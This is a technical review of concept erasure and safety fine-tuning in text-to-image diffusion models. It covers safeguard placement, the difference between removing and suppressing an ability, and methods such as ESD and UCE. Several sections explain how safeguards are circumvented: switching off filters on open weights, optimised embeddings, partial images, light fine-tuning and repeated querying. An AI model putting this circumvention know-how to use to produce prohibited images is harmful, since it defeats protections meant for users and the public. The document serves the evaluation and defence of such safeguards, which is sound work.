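# Robustness of Safety Fine-Tuning and Output Filtering in Text-to-Image Generators

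## How text-to-image generators work and where safeguards are placed

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. These systems reached the general public in 2022, when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Developers train them on very large sets of captioned images, mostly scraped from the web, and some of those images are sexual, violent or hateful. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that training on this data gives the models the ability to reproduce explicit content. Developers therefore add safeguards, ranging from cleaning the training data to screening finished pictures.

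A generator with such safeguards may decline to draw a nude because training has destroyed the ability or because something blocks it. The user, who sees only an error message or a clothed figure, cannot tell which. If the ability has been destroyed, no one who runs the model can use it unless someone trains the model to do it again. If the ability is intact behind a filter or a small change to the weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), the model is only as safe as that barrier. The research literature does not always distinguish these cases. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), describes one family of methods in one place as suppressing a concept and in another as removing it from what the model can generate. Each safeguard acts at a particular point between prompt and picture, so this section follows the process from start to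 finish.

### From prompt to picture

Given a harmless prompt such as "a bear watching a bird", a latent diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step. It is called "latent" because it does this on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and the early versions of Stable Diffusion follow it.

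The prompt first enters a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Early Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million captioned images in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In each batch of N image-caption pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion mismatched pairings. A photograph of a bear and the words "a photo of a bear" therefore end up with similar vectors, and the text encoder has already learned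 many visual associations before it is used in the generator.

Rombach and colleagues train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They chose this design to reduce computation, because training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time. To generate a new image, the program skips the encoder and starts with a grid of random numbers, or noise.

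A denoising network then turns this grid into a picture. Its training adds noise to the latent of a real image over many small steps. Each step multiplies the current latent by √(1 − β) and adds random noise of variance β, where β is a small number fixed in advance for that step. The network receives the noisy latent x, the encoded caption c and the step number, and returns e(x, c), its estimate of the noise n. Training minimises the average of ‖n − e(x, c)‖², the squared distance between the noise and the estimate. To generate an image, the program runs the network repeatedly, from 25 to 1,000 times in the models that Rombach and colleagues cite, and removes a little of the estimated noise each time.

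The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer inside the denoising network. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where the queries Q come from the positions in the half-finished picture, the keys K and values V come from the tokens of the prompt, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer compares each position's query with every token's key. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights settle how much of each token's value flows into that position. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted the weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, and found that the bear's pixels drew mostly on the word "bear". The layout of the picture was already visible in the maps from the early steps. They worked on Imagen, a Google model that denoises pixels instead of latents,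 though the attention formula is the same.

"Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control" describes two edits that bear on safety. The first scales the attention weights of a single word, which can make a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy without retraining. A concept can therefore be weakened in the image while the model keeps its ability to draw it. The second forces the attention maps from a picture of a bicycle onto a prompt that asks for a car. When this was done at every step, the model drew a bicycle. A diffusion model's output thus depends on more than the words in the prompt, so a safeguard that acts only on words covers only part of the process.

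After the last step, the image decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder, converts the latent into pixels in a single pass. A different random start, or seed, would have produced a very different picture of the bear, so a test that generates only one picture per prompt can miss a forbidden image that another seed would produce.

CLIP can also be used to check the generated image, because its two encoders can compare any picture with any text. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) define the score as 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the text vector and v is the image vector. They multiply by 2.5 because the raw similarities they saw ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. A raw similarity of 0.30 is therefore a CLIPScore of 0.75, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which measure each one reports. Researchers on erasure commonly use the score to test whether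 an altered model still follows ordinary prompts. The score is coarse. When a true caption was compared with a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong, the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

### Classifier-free guidance

In practice the program does not use the network's estimate as it stands. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed to exaggerate the effect of the prompt. During training they withheld the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a caption and without. At each step of generation the program asks for both estimates and combines them:

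e = e(x) + w[e(x, c) − e(x)]

Here x is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt, e(x) is the noise estimate without a prompt, and e(x, c) is the estimate with it. The e on the left is the estimate the program uses. The bracket contains the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance weight w multiplies that difference. As *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, the prompt has no effect at a weight of 0, a weight of 1 gives the plain prompted estimate, and a weight above 1 also moves the picture away from what the model would have drawn without the prompt. If e(x) is 0.20 and e(x, c) is 0.30 for one number in the grid, then with w = 5 the combined estimate is 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70, well above both. Higher weights produce pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less from one another.

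(Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)e(x, c) − w·e(x), so their w is one less than the w used here. The "classifier-free" in the name refers to an earlier technique, which took its direction from a separate image classifier that developers had to train on noisy images.)

Erasure methods build on this formula because the difference in brackets points toward the concept that c encodes. If a developer wants to keep that concept out of pictures, reversing the sign gives a direction away from it. Some methods apply the reversed difference while a picture is being generated, and others use it as the target for retraining the weights. The term e(x) reflects what the model learned from its training images in general, without a prompt, so changing how the model responds to particular words does not necessarily change e(x).

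### Generators that include a language model

A CLIP text encoder only converts a request into vectors. The most widely used products now involve a language model, which can interpret a long conversation, write a fuller prompt than the user did, or reply that it will not make the image, all before image generation starts. In some designs, the language model passes a prompt to a separate diffusion model, while in others a single network handles both text and image.

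OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, is of this kind. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, it can reason about a request and search the web before it produces an image, and Google's Nano Banana Pro also has a reasoning stage. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced the successor on September 8, with better editing over several turns and better editing of users' reference photos. OpenAI says its image products generate more than 3 billion pictures a week. If one in a million of those broke the rules and got past every check, more than 3,000 would get through each week.

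The erasure literature deals mainly with a different kind of system. Both surveys explain the methods using Stable Diffusion, with its CLIP encoder and cross-attention layers. Kim and Qi caution that methods that alter the denoising network must be adapted or redesigned for a network with a different structure, and Stable Diffusion itself changed structure with version 3. Experiments on the older models can show what erasure does inside a network researchers can inspect, but they are at best indirect evidence about the hosted products of 2026.

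### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can place safeguards at six points, which the table lists in the order they apply. How much protection each provides depends on the access users have to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT Images, runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service.

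| Safeguard | What it acts on | User of an open-weight model | User of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Images and captions, before training | Has no switch for it, but can train the model further | Cannot change it |
| Safety fine-tuning, including concept erasure | Weights of the text encoder or the denoising network | Has no switch for it, but can train the model further | Cannot change it |
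| Prompt filter | The request, before any drawing | Can switch it off | Cannot switch it off |
| Refusal by a language model | The request or the conversation | Can leave out a separate language model; has to alter the weights if the same network draws | Cannot switch it off |
| Steering during sampling | The noise estimate at each step | Can switch it off | Cannot switch it off |
| Output filter | The finished picture | Can switch it off | Cannot switch it off |

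For open-weight models, the key distinction is whether a safeguard is part of the weights. Filters and steering are part of the program around the network, and anyone who runs that program on their own machine can remove them. Only the safeguards in the first two rows, and any refusal that the drawing network itself has learned, are included in every copy of the model. This is why so much research has gone into concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Kim and Qi also count steering and some prompt filters as erasure, but that grouping is unhelpful for judging whether a model has lost an ability, because those measures leave the weights unchanged and turning them off restores the original model.

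Users of a hosted model control only the text and images they submit and the settings the provider offers, regardless of what the network can still draw. The provider can combine several checks and revise them quickly. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 model for detailed, multi-image outputs*, reports that, according to OpenAI, its system checks requests before generation, filters risky images that users upload, and reviews the final picture. OpenAI also said it had tested these checks with prompts designed to elicit violent and sexual content, among other things. These are the company's own claims, and they describe the service's output rather than what the underlying model can draw. Xie and colleagues conclude that erasure is necessary because people can circumvent output filters. That conclusion holds for open-weight models, where the filter is optional anyway, but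 is less obvious for hosted models, where erasure would be one more layer among several.

### What the rules forbid, and why studies concentrate on nudity

Prohibited images are usually called NSFW ("not safe for work"). Xie and colleagues include nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols in this category. Researchers also erase artists' styles, objects and celebrity likenesses from models, partly because of copyright and partly because these are convenient test cases.

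The experiments focus mainly on nudity, because providers widely prohibit it, which makes the results useful, and because it is comparatively easy to label. A person or an image classifier can usually tell from the picture alone whether a body is uncovered, and can label thousands of pictures at little cost. Violence is harder to label because blood also appears in surgery and in paintings of battles, and somebody has to decide how much is too much. For hate symbols, the picture alone may not be enough to decide, because a swastika can appear on a neo-Nazi poster, in a history textbook or over the door of a Hindu temple.

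Nudity is not easy to erase, even though it is easy to label. According to Xie and colleagues, erasure methods generally assume that concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, so that one can be removed while related ones stay. A nude figure shares its anatomy, skin and posture with many pictures that a generator is supposed to make, from swimmers to medical drawings, and developers who remove too much will damage those as well. Abstract concepts pose a different difficulty. Xie and colleagues describe one method that retrains parts of the text encoder on four images per concept. It works for concepts with a clear visual location but struggles with "freedom". Hateful meaning is arguably closer to "freedom" than to a bare torso, so success at erasing nudity is little evidence that a method can erase hateful meaning.

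## What it means to remove a capability rather than suppress it

Before claiming that a model can no longer draw a concept, a researcher has to define the concept. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept by a yes-or-no property and a function that returns true for every image showing something with that property. For "wearing glasses", the property is having glasses on the face. In practice the function is a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another model. Two teams with different judges can look at the same images and disagree on whether the model can still draw nudity.

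"Removal" is also ambiguous. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use it to mean taking the influence of particular training examples out of a model, which a developer can guarantee by deleting the examples and retraining from scratch. They count methods that only make some kind of output less likely as suppression, even when those methods change the weights, so nearly all concept erasure is suppression by their definition.

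The safety of an image generator depends more on what the model can do than on the history of its data. A capability is removed if the model cannot produce the concept under any input, and restoring it is about as hard as teaching it from scratch. It is suppressed if the model stops producing the concept under some inputs but can still produce it under others. Deleting data does not guarantee removal. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, retrain, and still have a model that draws him, perhaps because photographs of people in Halloween costumes stayed in the data.

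### Five senses of "cannot"

A model has an ability only if it can produce the result with some reliability. A program that coloured every pixel at random would eventually produce any picture, but we wouldn't say it could draw. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behaviour for which a model's average score stays above a baseline, even when the request changes slightly. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. This division is too coarse for safety because it groups prompting with steering, and almost anyone can write a prompt but far fewer people can intervene inside a network. It is more useful to distinguish five senses of "cannot draw", ordered roughly by how much a tester is allowed to try.

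The weakest evidence that a model has lost a concept is that it does not draw the concept under ordinary prompts, which name it or plainly describe it. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers most often judge suppression this way. But Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. If a model produces a landscape for the prompt "dog", then, the model may have no knowledge of dogs left, or it may only have stopped connecting the word to them.

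A stronger claim is that no text at all will produce the concept. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, make this exact. An altered model achieves ε-robust unlearning of a concept if, for every prompt p,

Pr(the image shows the concept | p) ≤ ε

A model has lost the ability to produce a concept only if it fails to do so for every prompt, including prompts that don't name the concept. A model trained to avoid "horse" may still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack", because text encoders often treat a prompt as a loose bag of words, and "jockey" and "racetrack" are associated with horses. Testing can disprove a claim of removal by finding one prompt that works, but no finite number of failed prompts can prove it.

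The third sense extends the claim to inputs other than text. A tester may give the model a picture with a hole in it, a latent that another model has partly denoised, or a word embedding that an optimiser has adjusted until the concept appears, and which need not correspond to any word. These inputs can themselves supply the concept, because a half-finished picture already contains its layout and an embedding holds hundreds of freely chosen numbers. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with text, where a user's prompt supplies what the developer removed and the model then behaves as if it had retained that knowledge. The sensible control is to run the same probe on a model that never learned the concept. If that model also draws it, the probe has shown little about what erasure left behind.

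Fourth, the model may be unable to draw the concept even after modest further training. Testing this requires defining "modest" with a number, such as a count of images or hours, and comparing the erased model with one that never learned the concept. If the erased model relearns horses in a tenth of the steps that a model that never learned to draw them needs, it has kept some of what it learned about horses. If both take equally long, quick relearning shows only that horses are easy to learn.

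The last sense of removal is that no trace of the concept remains in the model's internal representations or in the likelihood it assigns to pictures of the concept. This is hard to verify. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models spread a concept over many internal features, so finding no trace in one place is little evidence about the rest. Erasure can also leave marks, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents a method that uses them to identify erased concepts without generating any images. Such marks reveal what the developer tried to remove, but they don't mean the model can still draw it. The absence of traces also doesn't guarantee resistance to training, because a model with no trace of horses may still learn them quickly from what it knows about donkeys.

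An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as with most hosted models. White-box access means having the weights, as everyone does with an open-weight model. The distinction is not always clear. Some hosted services let customers upload pictures for editing, which allows them to try partial images. Creţu and colleagues also note that some providers sell further training of models whose weights they keep secret.

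| The claim about the model | Access an attacker needs to test it |
|---|---|
| Does not draw the concept under ordinary prompts | Ordinary use of the service or the model |
| Does not draw it under any text | Black-box, with time to try many prompts |
| Does not draw it under any other input | Image upload for partial pictures; white-box for optimised embeddings and chosen starting noise |
| Does not draw it after modest further training | White-box, or a provider that sells fine-tuning |
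| Holds no trace of it | White-box, usually with the original model for comparison |

### Difficulty as effort

All five claims are absolute, so real tests cannot fully establish them. Creţu and colleagues describe an attack as a game. The attacker may first alter the model, then uses some strategy to choose prompts and starting noise, generates an image and submits it to a judge. The attacker wins if the judge finds the content the attacker wanted. Ideally, no strategy would win. They argue that nobody can prove this of a real generator, because the theory of what these models can do is not mature enough, and that nobody can try every prompt with every grid of noise. However, a tester can estimate how much effort a given strategy needs.

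Let r be the chance that one query succeeds. If the queries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty Q is the smallest number of queries n for which the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, reaches a chosen level. If r = 0.2 and the level is 95%, Q is 14, because thirteen queries give 1 − 0.8¹³ = 0.945 and fourteen give 0.956. For this model, a study that counts single images would correctly report a success rate of 20%, while one that gives the attacker fourteen images per attempt would correctly report 96%.

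The same arithmetic shows that a small ε may offer little protection. Suppose a model meets Wang and colleagues' definition with ε = 0.01, and an attacker has found a prompt that reaches that limit. The attacker then needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of success, which a person could send in an evening and a script could send faster.

Creţu and colleagues convert the number of queries, Q, into attack time. If altering the model takes t₁ and generating and judging each image takes t₂, the attack takes t₁ + t₂ × Q. The developer wants this total to exceed some long period, and the paper suggests 20 years as an example. At an assumed five seconds per image, 20 years allows about 126 million queries, so r, the success rate per query, would have to be below roughly one in 42 million. Ordinary experiments cannot establish a rate that low. If 3,000 images produce no successes, we can conclude only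 that r is below about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

The formula also assumes that every query has the same chance of success, but prompts differ. If half of all prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, r averages 0.2. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it will never have more than a 50% chance of success, however many images the model generates. An attacker who switches prompts after failures will do much better. Q therefore depends on the attacker's strategy as well as the model, so a high Q against a poor strategy is weak evidence of safety.

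For hosted models, Creţu and colleagues say that defences should aim to make Q very large. A provider can add to the difficulty by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts. For open-weight models, they say t₁ should come close to the long period itself, so that successfully altering the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Someone who has the weights spends t₁ only once, and afterwards r may be as high as it was before the safeguard, so a large Q on the original model offers no protection. One person can also alter the model and share the copy with everyone else. Training from scratch is the natural benchmark because no safeguard on a released model can stop someone who has the means to build another one. Current practice is far from this standard, as Creţu and colleagues say that common ways of adapting a model take less than an hour on a small graphics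 processor.

Their standard is stricter than removal. A model that has lost one concept but still knows thousands of related ones may relearn that concept with little training, just as it would learn any new object. A developer could therefore prove that the capability is gone by the definition above and still release unsafe weights.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two conceptual models of what erasure does inside a network. In guidance-based avoidance, the model learns to steer away from the concept when prompted for it, but what it originally learned about the concept may remain intact. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the likelihood that the model assigns to images of the concept, regardless of how generation is guided.

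A standard identity of probability makes the contrast clearer:

P(picture | prompt) ∝ P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)

The first factor on the right is the probability the model assigns to a picture without a prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits the picture. Guidance amplifies the second factor. Avoidance also changes the second factor, while destruction shrinks the first. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures a model generates without a prompt show a dog. Pure destruction would reduce that number to almost zero, while pure avoidance would leave it at about 100, even though the word "dog" would no longer produce those pictures.

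Avoidance and destruction should lead to different results when someone tries to recover a concept. If the model has only learned to avoid generating dogs, an optimised embedding, a partial picture or extra noise during sampling may bring them back, since each bypasses the blocked route from the prompt. If the edit has destroyed the model's ability to generate dogs, none of these should work. Avoidance therefore fits a model that passes tests with ordinary prompts but fails when a tester can use other inputs. A model that has lost the ability should pass both kinds of test, but further training might still bring dogs back, since it can raise a likelihood that earlier training lowered.

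Destruction and avoidance also differ in what the model draws instead. After destruction, the word "dog" still steers the model towards dogs, but dog images are now very unlikely, so the model produces the closest likely image and the replacements should resemble one another. After avoidance, the word no longer steers the model, so the replacements should vary as unprompted pictures do. Strengthening the edit should move a destroyed concept steadily further from where it began, while an avoided concept should move and then level off once the prompt has no effect. Lu and colleagues concede that these signs can mislead, since avoidance sometimes produces a consistent replacement too.

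Destruction should harm neighbouring concepts more than avoidance does, because it changes which images the model is likely to produce under every prompt. Lu and colleagues find that some methods resemble destruction under one probe and avoidance under another, so the division is not absolute. They studied only objects and art styles, and even for styles they are unsure what ideal erasure would be. For example, they ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's.

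### The argument that the ability remains

Most safeguards arguably suppress a capability rather than remove it. A general-purpose generator can depict human bodies because its users want pictures of people, and prohibited images consist of features that the model keeps for permitted ones. Safety training mainly changes which prompts produce the prohibited images, so the ability to make them remains, and someone with enough access can use it.

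It is hard to deny that the model represents bodies, but a model can represent something it cannot draw. A developer who trains a generator from scratch usually trains only the denoising network and uses a ready-made text encoder. The encoder may have a good vector for a word whose referent the denoiser has never seen, so finding "nudity" in the encoder with a probe would not show whether the generator can draw it. This objection is weaker for a denoiser that draws convincing swimmers, because that network has clearly learned a good deal about bodies and not just about words. Even so, it may have learned little about what swimwear covers.

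The claim about shared features has some mathematics behind it. Wang and colleagues record the averaged output of one cross-attention layer for many prompts, and call the set of outputs that lead to a concept its activation region. Their entanglement coefficient κ is the share of one concept's region that overlaps with the regions of others. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 they estimate it at 0.81 for horses, which overlap with donkeys and foals, and at 0.27 for castles. They assume that the chance of drawing a concept changes by at most L for each unit by which these outputs move. To bring that chance from near 1 down to ε, an edit must then move the outputs by at least (1 − ε)/L. Part of the movement falls on the overlap, so γ, the average disturbance to other concepts, obeys

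γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Rearranging gives ε ≥ 1 − Lγ/κ. If κ is 0.8 and the edit is gentle enough that Lγ is 0.2, then ε is at least 0.75, so some prompt must still produce the concept about three times in four. Under these assumptions, a method that barely affects the neighbours of an entangled concept has not robustly erased that concept. None of the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues tested avoided this trade-off. Averaged over five objects, no method kept the concept out of more than 90% of the images whose prompts requested it while retaining more than 80% of the original model's success with related concepts.

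The theorem supports the argument for suppression but does not settle it. The volume of the overlap does not by itself determine how many other prompts fall within it, so the proof needs a further regularity assumption. The bound also concerns changes in internal representations, and a model whose representation of donkeys has shifted may still draw them well. The overlap for a given concept varies between models, with the estimate for castles rising from 0.27 to 0.72 on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. Wang and colleagues tested no harmful content. Nudity plausibly overlaps heavily with permitted pictures of people, but the results for horses do not establish this.

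A more basic objection to the claim about shared features is that a model can have all the parts of an image and still be unable to combine them. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones, which the training data lacked. At first the models drew something close to a class they had seen. Until about 6,000 training steps, no method that Park and colleagues tried produced small blue circles. After that, adding a "blue" component inside the network produced them in every run, as did feeding in an exaggerated colour value. Ordinary inputs began to work only at around 8,000 steps, and in some runs never did. A model can therefore be able to combine the parts even when ordinary prompting gives no sign of it.

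This experiment lends some support to the claim that safety training mainly redirects prompts. Park and colleagues replaced the input-processing module of a partly trained model with the one from a fully trained model. The partly trained model could then draw the missing combination, from about the same stage of training at which their other interventions began to work. In these small networks, learning to draw something was therefore partly separate from learning to draw it on request. If training can add the ability to draw something on request without changing the underlying ability to draw it, training can presumably also remove the former without changing the latter. Whether a particular safeguard works this way has to be tested. Destruction-based methods lower the likelihood of the concept itself, so the claim is false of them to the extent that they succeed. The claim does not apply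 to data filtering, which acts before the model has learned anything.

Even if all these claims are true, "the ability remains" leaves open who can use it. If only an optimised embedding can reach the ability, anyone who downloads the weights can use it, but customers of a hosted service that accepts only text cannot. If text prompts succeed once in 42 million attempts, the ability exists but is nearly useless to those customers. The argument is strong for open-weight models after light fine-tuning and weaker for heavily altered models. For hosted models, it mostly shows that the provider depends on the barriers around the network.

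### Three hard cases

A generator might draw nude marble statues and medical anatomy but no photographic nudes. If the judge counts every uncovered body, the model immediately fails even the weakest test. If the judge exempts art and medicine, the model may pass under ordinary prompts, but the narrower definition doesn't change the network, which has still learned body shapes from statues and realistic skin from photographs of clothed people. The argument from shared features is most convincing in this case, but it predicts only that the model can probably combine the two. To find out whether it can, a developer has to test it with inputs that go beyond plain requests.

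A model that has seen the parts of a prohibited image but never the whole is harder to classify, because what it learns depends on how its training data presented the parts. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, the training images included red triangles but no blue ones, and some captions left out the word "red". With complete captions, the model learned to draw blue triangles. As more captions omitted the word, its triangles turned purple and then red. When every caption omitted it, the model drew only red triangles, whatever colour the input specified, because it had learned to treat redness as part of being a triangle. With half of the captions incomplete, ordinary inputs failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated inputs worked fully after about 1,000. Park and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, holding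 back images of women in hats. After two million steps the model still did not draw women in hats when the input specified them, but it did when the researchers intervened on its internal representations. These are small models with few concepts, and Park and colleagues warn that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. Still, the results count against inferring that a model cannot produce an image because its training data lacked the whole, or that it can because the data contained the parts.

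A model that cannot draw people at all should be the clearest case of removal. Creţu and colleagues cite a model trained on data without people, whose developers could not get it to draw a person by prompting. The model has no human body to combine with other concepts, so the argument from shared features does not apply. However, the evidence covers only the prompts the developers tried. If the model used a ready-made text encoder, that encoder would still hold a vector for "person", so the model would fail the strictest definition of removal unless the tester specified which network had to be free of traces. Further training could also teach the model to draw people, and Creţu and colleagues show in general that fine-tuning can introduce a concept even after perfect filtering. Such a model may well lack the ability to draw people in every sense that concerns inputs, but if its weights were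 openly released, a few hours of training could be enough to add that ability.

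## How safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights

Training a generator from scratch is expensive, so developers who want to remove a concept usually adjust the weights of a finished model that can already draw it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the computation for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images at 150,000 GPU-hours. Adjusting a finished model's weights to remove one concept takes from about a second to a little over two days, depending on the method.

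Each method must specify what the model should generate instead when someone requests the concept, and which weights may change to produce that output. These choices largely determine how reliably the method removes the concept and how much else it removes.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no images, only a name for the concept, such as "nudity". The derivation starts from the distribution of pictures that the developer would like the edited model to have. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a picture x, and P(c | x) the probability that x fits the concept c. The new distribution is

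P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose two pictures were equally likely before, and the concept fits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. With η = 1, the second picture becomes 90 times as likely as the first.

A denoising network outputs noise estimates and not probabilities, but the two are related. Apart from a scaling factor, the noise estimate points against the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Bayes' rule gives P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients, the term P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture, which leaves

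∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

Replacing each gradient with the matching noise estimate gives the training target:

target = e(x) − η[e(x, c) − e(x)]

The bracket is the classifier-free guidance direction with its sign reversed. The model being edited first produces a partly denoised image for the prompt c. A frozen copy of the original model then estimates the noise in that image with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two estimates into a target. Training moves the edited model's estimate for c towards that target by minimising the squared distance between them. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 updates.

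In the earlier example, e(x) is 0.20 and e(x, c) is 0.30, so the target is 0.10 with η = 1 and −0.10 with η = 3. If training reaches the target of 0.10 and leaves e(x) unchanged, then at a guidance weight of 5 the program uses 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.30, where the original model gave 0.70. Guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull it towards the concept.

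In the derivation, P_new describes everything the model draws, including what it draws without a prompt, but the training loss only constrains the estimate for the prompt c. In the previous section's terms, the derivation describes destruction, but the training may achieve only avoidance. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users cannot circumvent the edit even if they have the weights, and later researchers tested this with other inputs.

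Researchers have also questioned ESD's training target. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other images. A later method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, trains the model to treat the concept as an empty prompt, which amounts to setting η = 0. Other methods substitute a broader concept, so a request for a Van Gogh might produce a generic painting. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that reversed guidance is a poor target for nudity in particular, because several methods using it could not reduce nudity beyond a certain point.

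### Cross-attention or the other layers

The two main versions of ESD train different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the picture. ESD-u changes the other layers of the denoising network, including self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another. Gandikota and colleagues compared how cross-attention and self-attention contributed to similar pictures of a car. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the word "car" was in the prompt, whereas self-attention helped form the car either way.

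ESD-x therefore suits a concept that people normally request by name. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x changed other artists' styles little, but erasing it with ESD-u also removed some of his characteristics from images in their styles. Gandikota and colleagues preferred ESD-u for nudity because a model can produce nudes for prompts that don't mention nudity.

They tested it on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues drew from real users' requests for *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u with η = 1 reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417, despite its filtered training data.

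Strengthening the edit removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary objects, such as golf balls and petrol pumps, by 7%. At η = 3, it removed 88% and lowered accuracy by 14%, and at η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. Raising η from 1 to 10 removed nine percentage points more nudity but made the loss of accuracy nearly five times as large.

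When Gandikota and colleagues erased one of ten objects at a time, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, and its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase, with accuracy falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edited model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building. An edit to "nudity" could similarly remove the most distinctive features and leave much of the rest, so the measured result depends heavily on the choice of detector.

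### Solving for the weights in one step

Cross-attention multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get its key and by another to get its value. ESD-x changes these matrices gradually. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new ones directly, in under a minute. Their method, UCE, takes a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each edited concept c, the developer picks a replacement output v\*. The new matrix W minimises

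Σ_E ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

where W_old is the original matrix and p runs over the preserved concepts. The first sum is small when edited concepts produce their replacements, and the second when preserved concepts produce what they did before. Both are squares of linear expressions, so setting the derivative to zero gives an exact answer:

W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ppᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ)⁻¹

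To erase an artist, the developer can use the output for "art" as v\*. For nudity, UCE uses the output for an empty prompt.

Suppose that every token vector has only two numbers and that W_old leaves vectors unchanged. The developer wants to erase c = (1, 0) by giving it the output of a harmless concept p = (0, 1), while keeping p's output the same. The formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which sends both vectors to (0, 1). But it also changes the output of a neighbouring concept q = (0.8, 0.6), which the developer forgot to list, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), removing the component that q shared with c.

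Adding q to the preserved list only partly solves the problem. Because q is a mixture of c and p, no matrix can satisfy all three requirements. The formula returns the best compromise, with rows (0.32, 0.24) and (0.68, 0.76). The output for c is (0.32, 0.68), which keeps about a third of what the edit was meant to remove. The output for q is (0.40, 1.00), which has lost half of what it shared with c. This is a small example of the trade-off that Wang and colleagues proved for entangled concepts under their assumptions.

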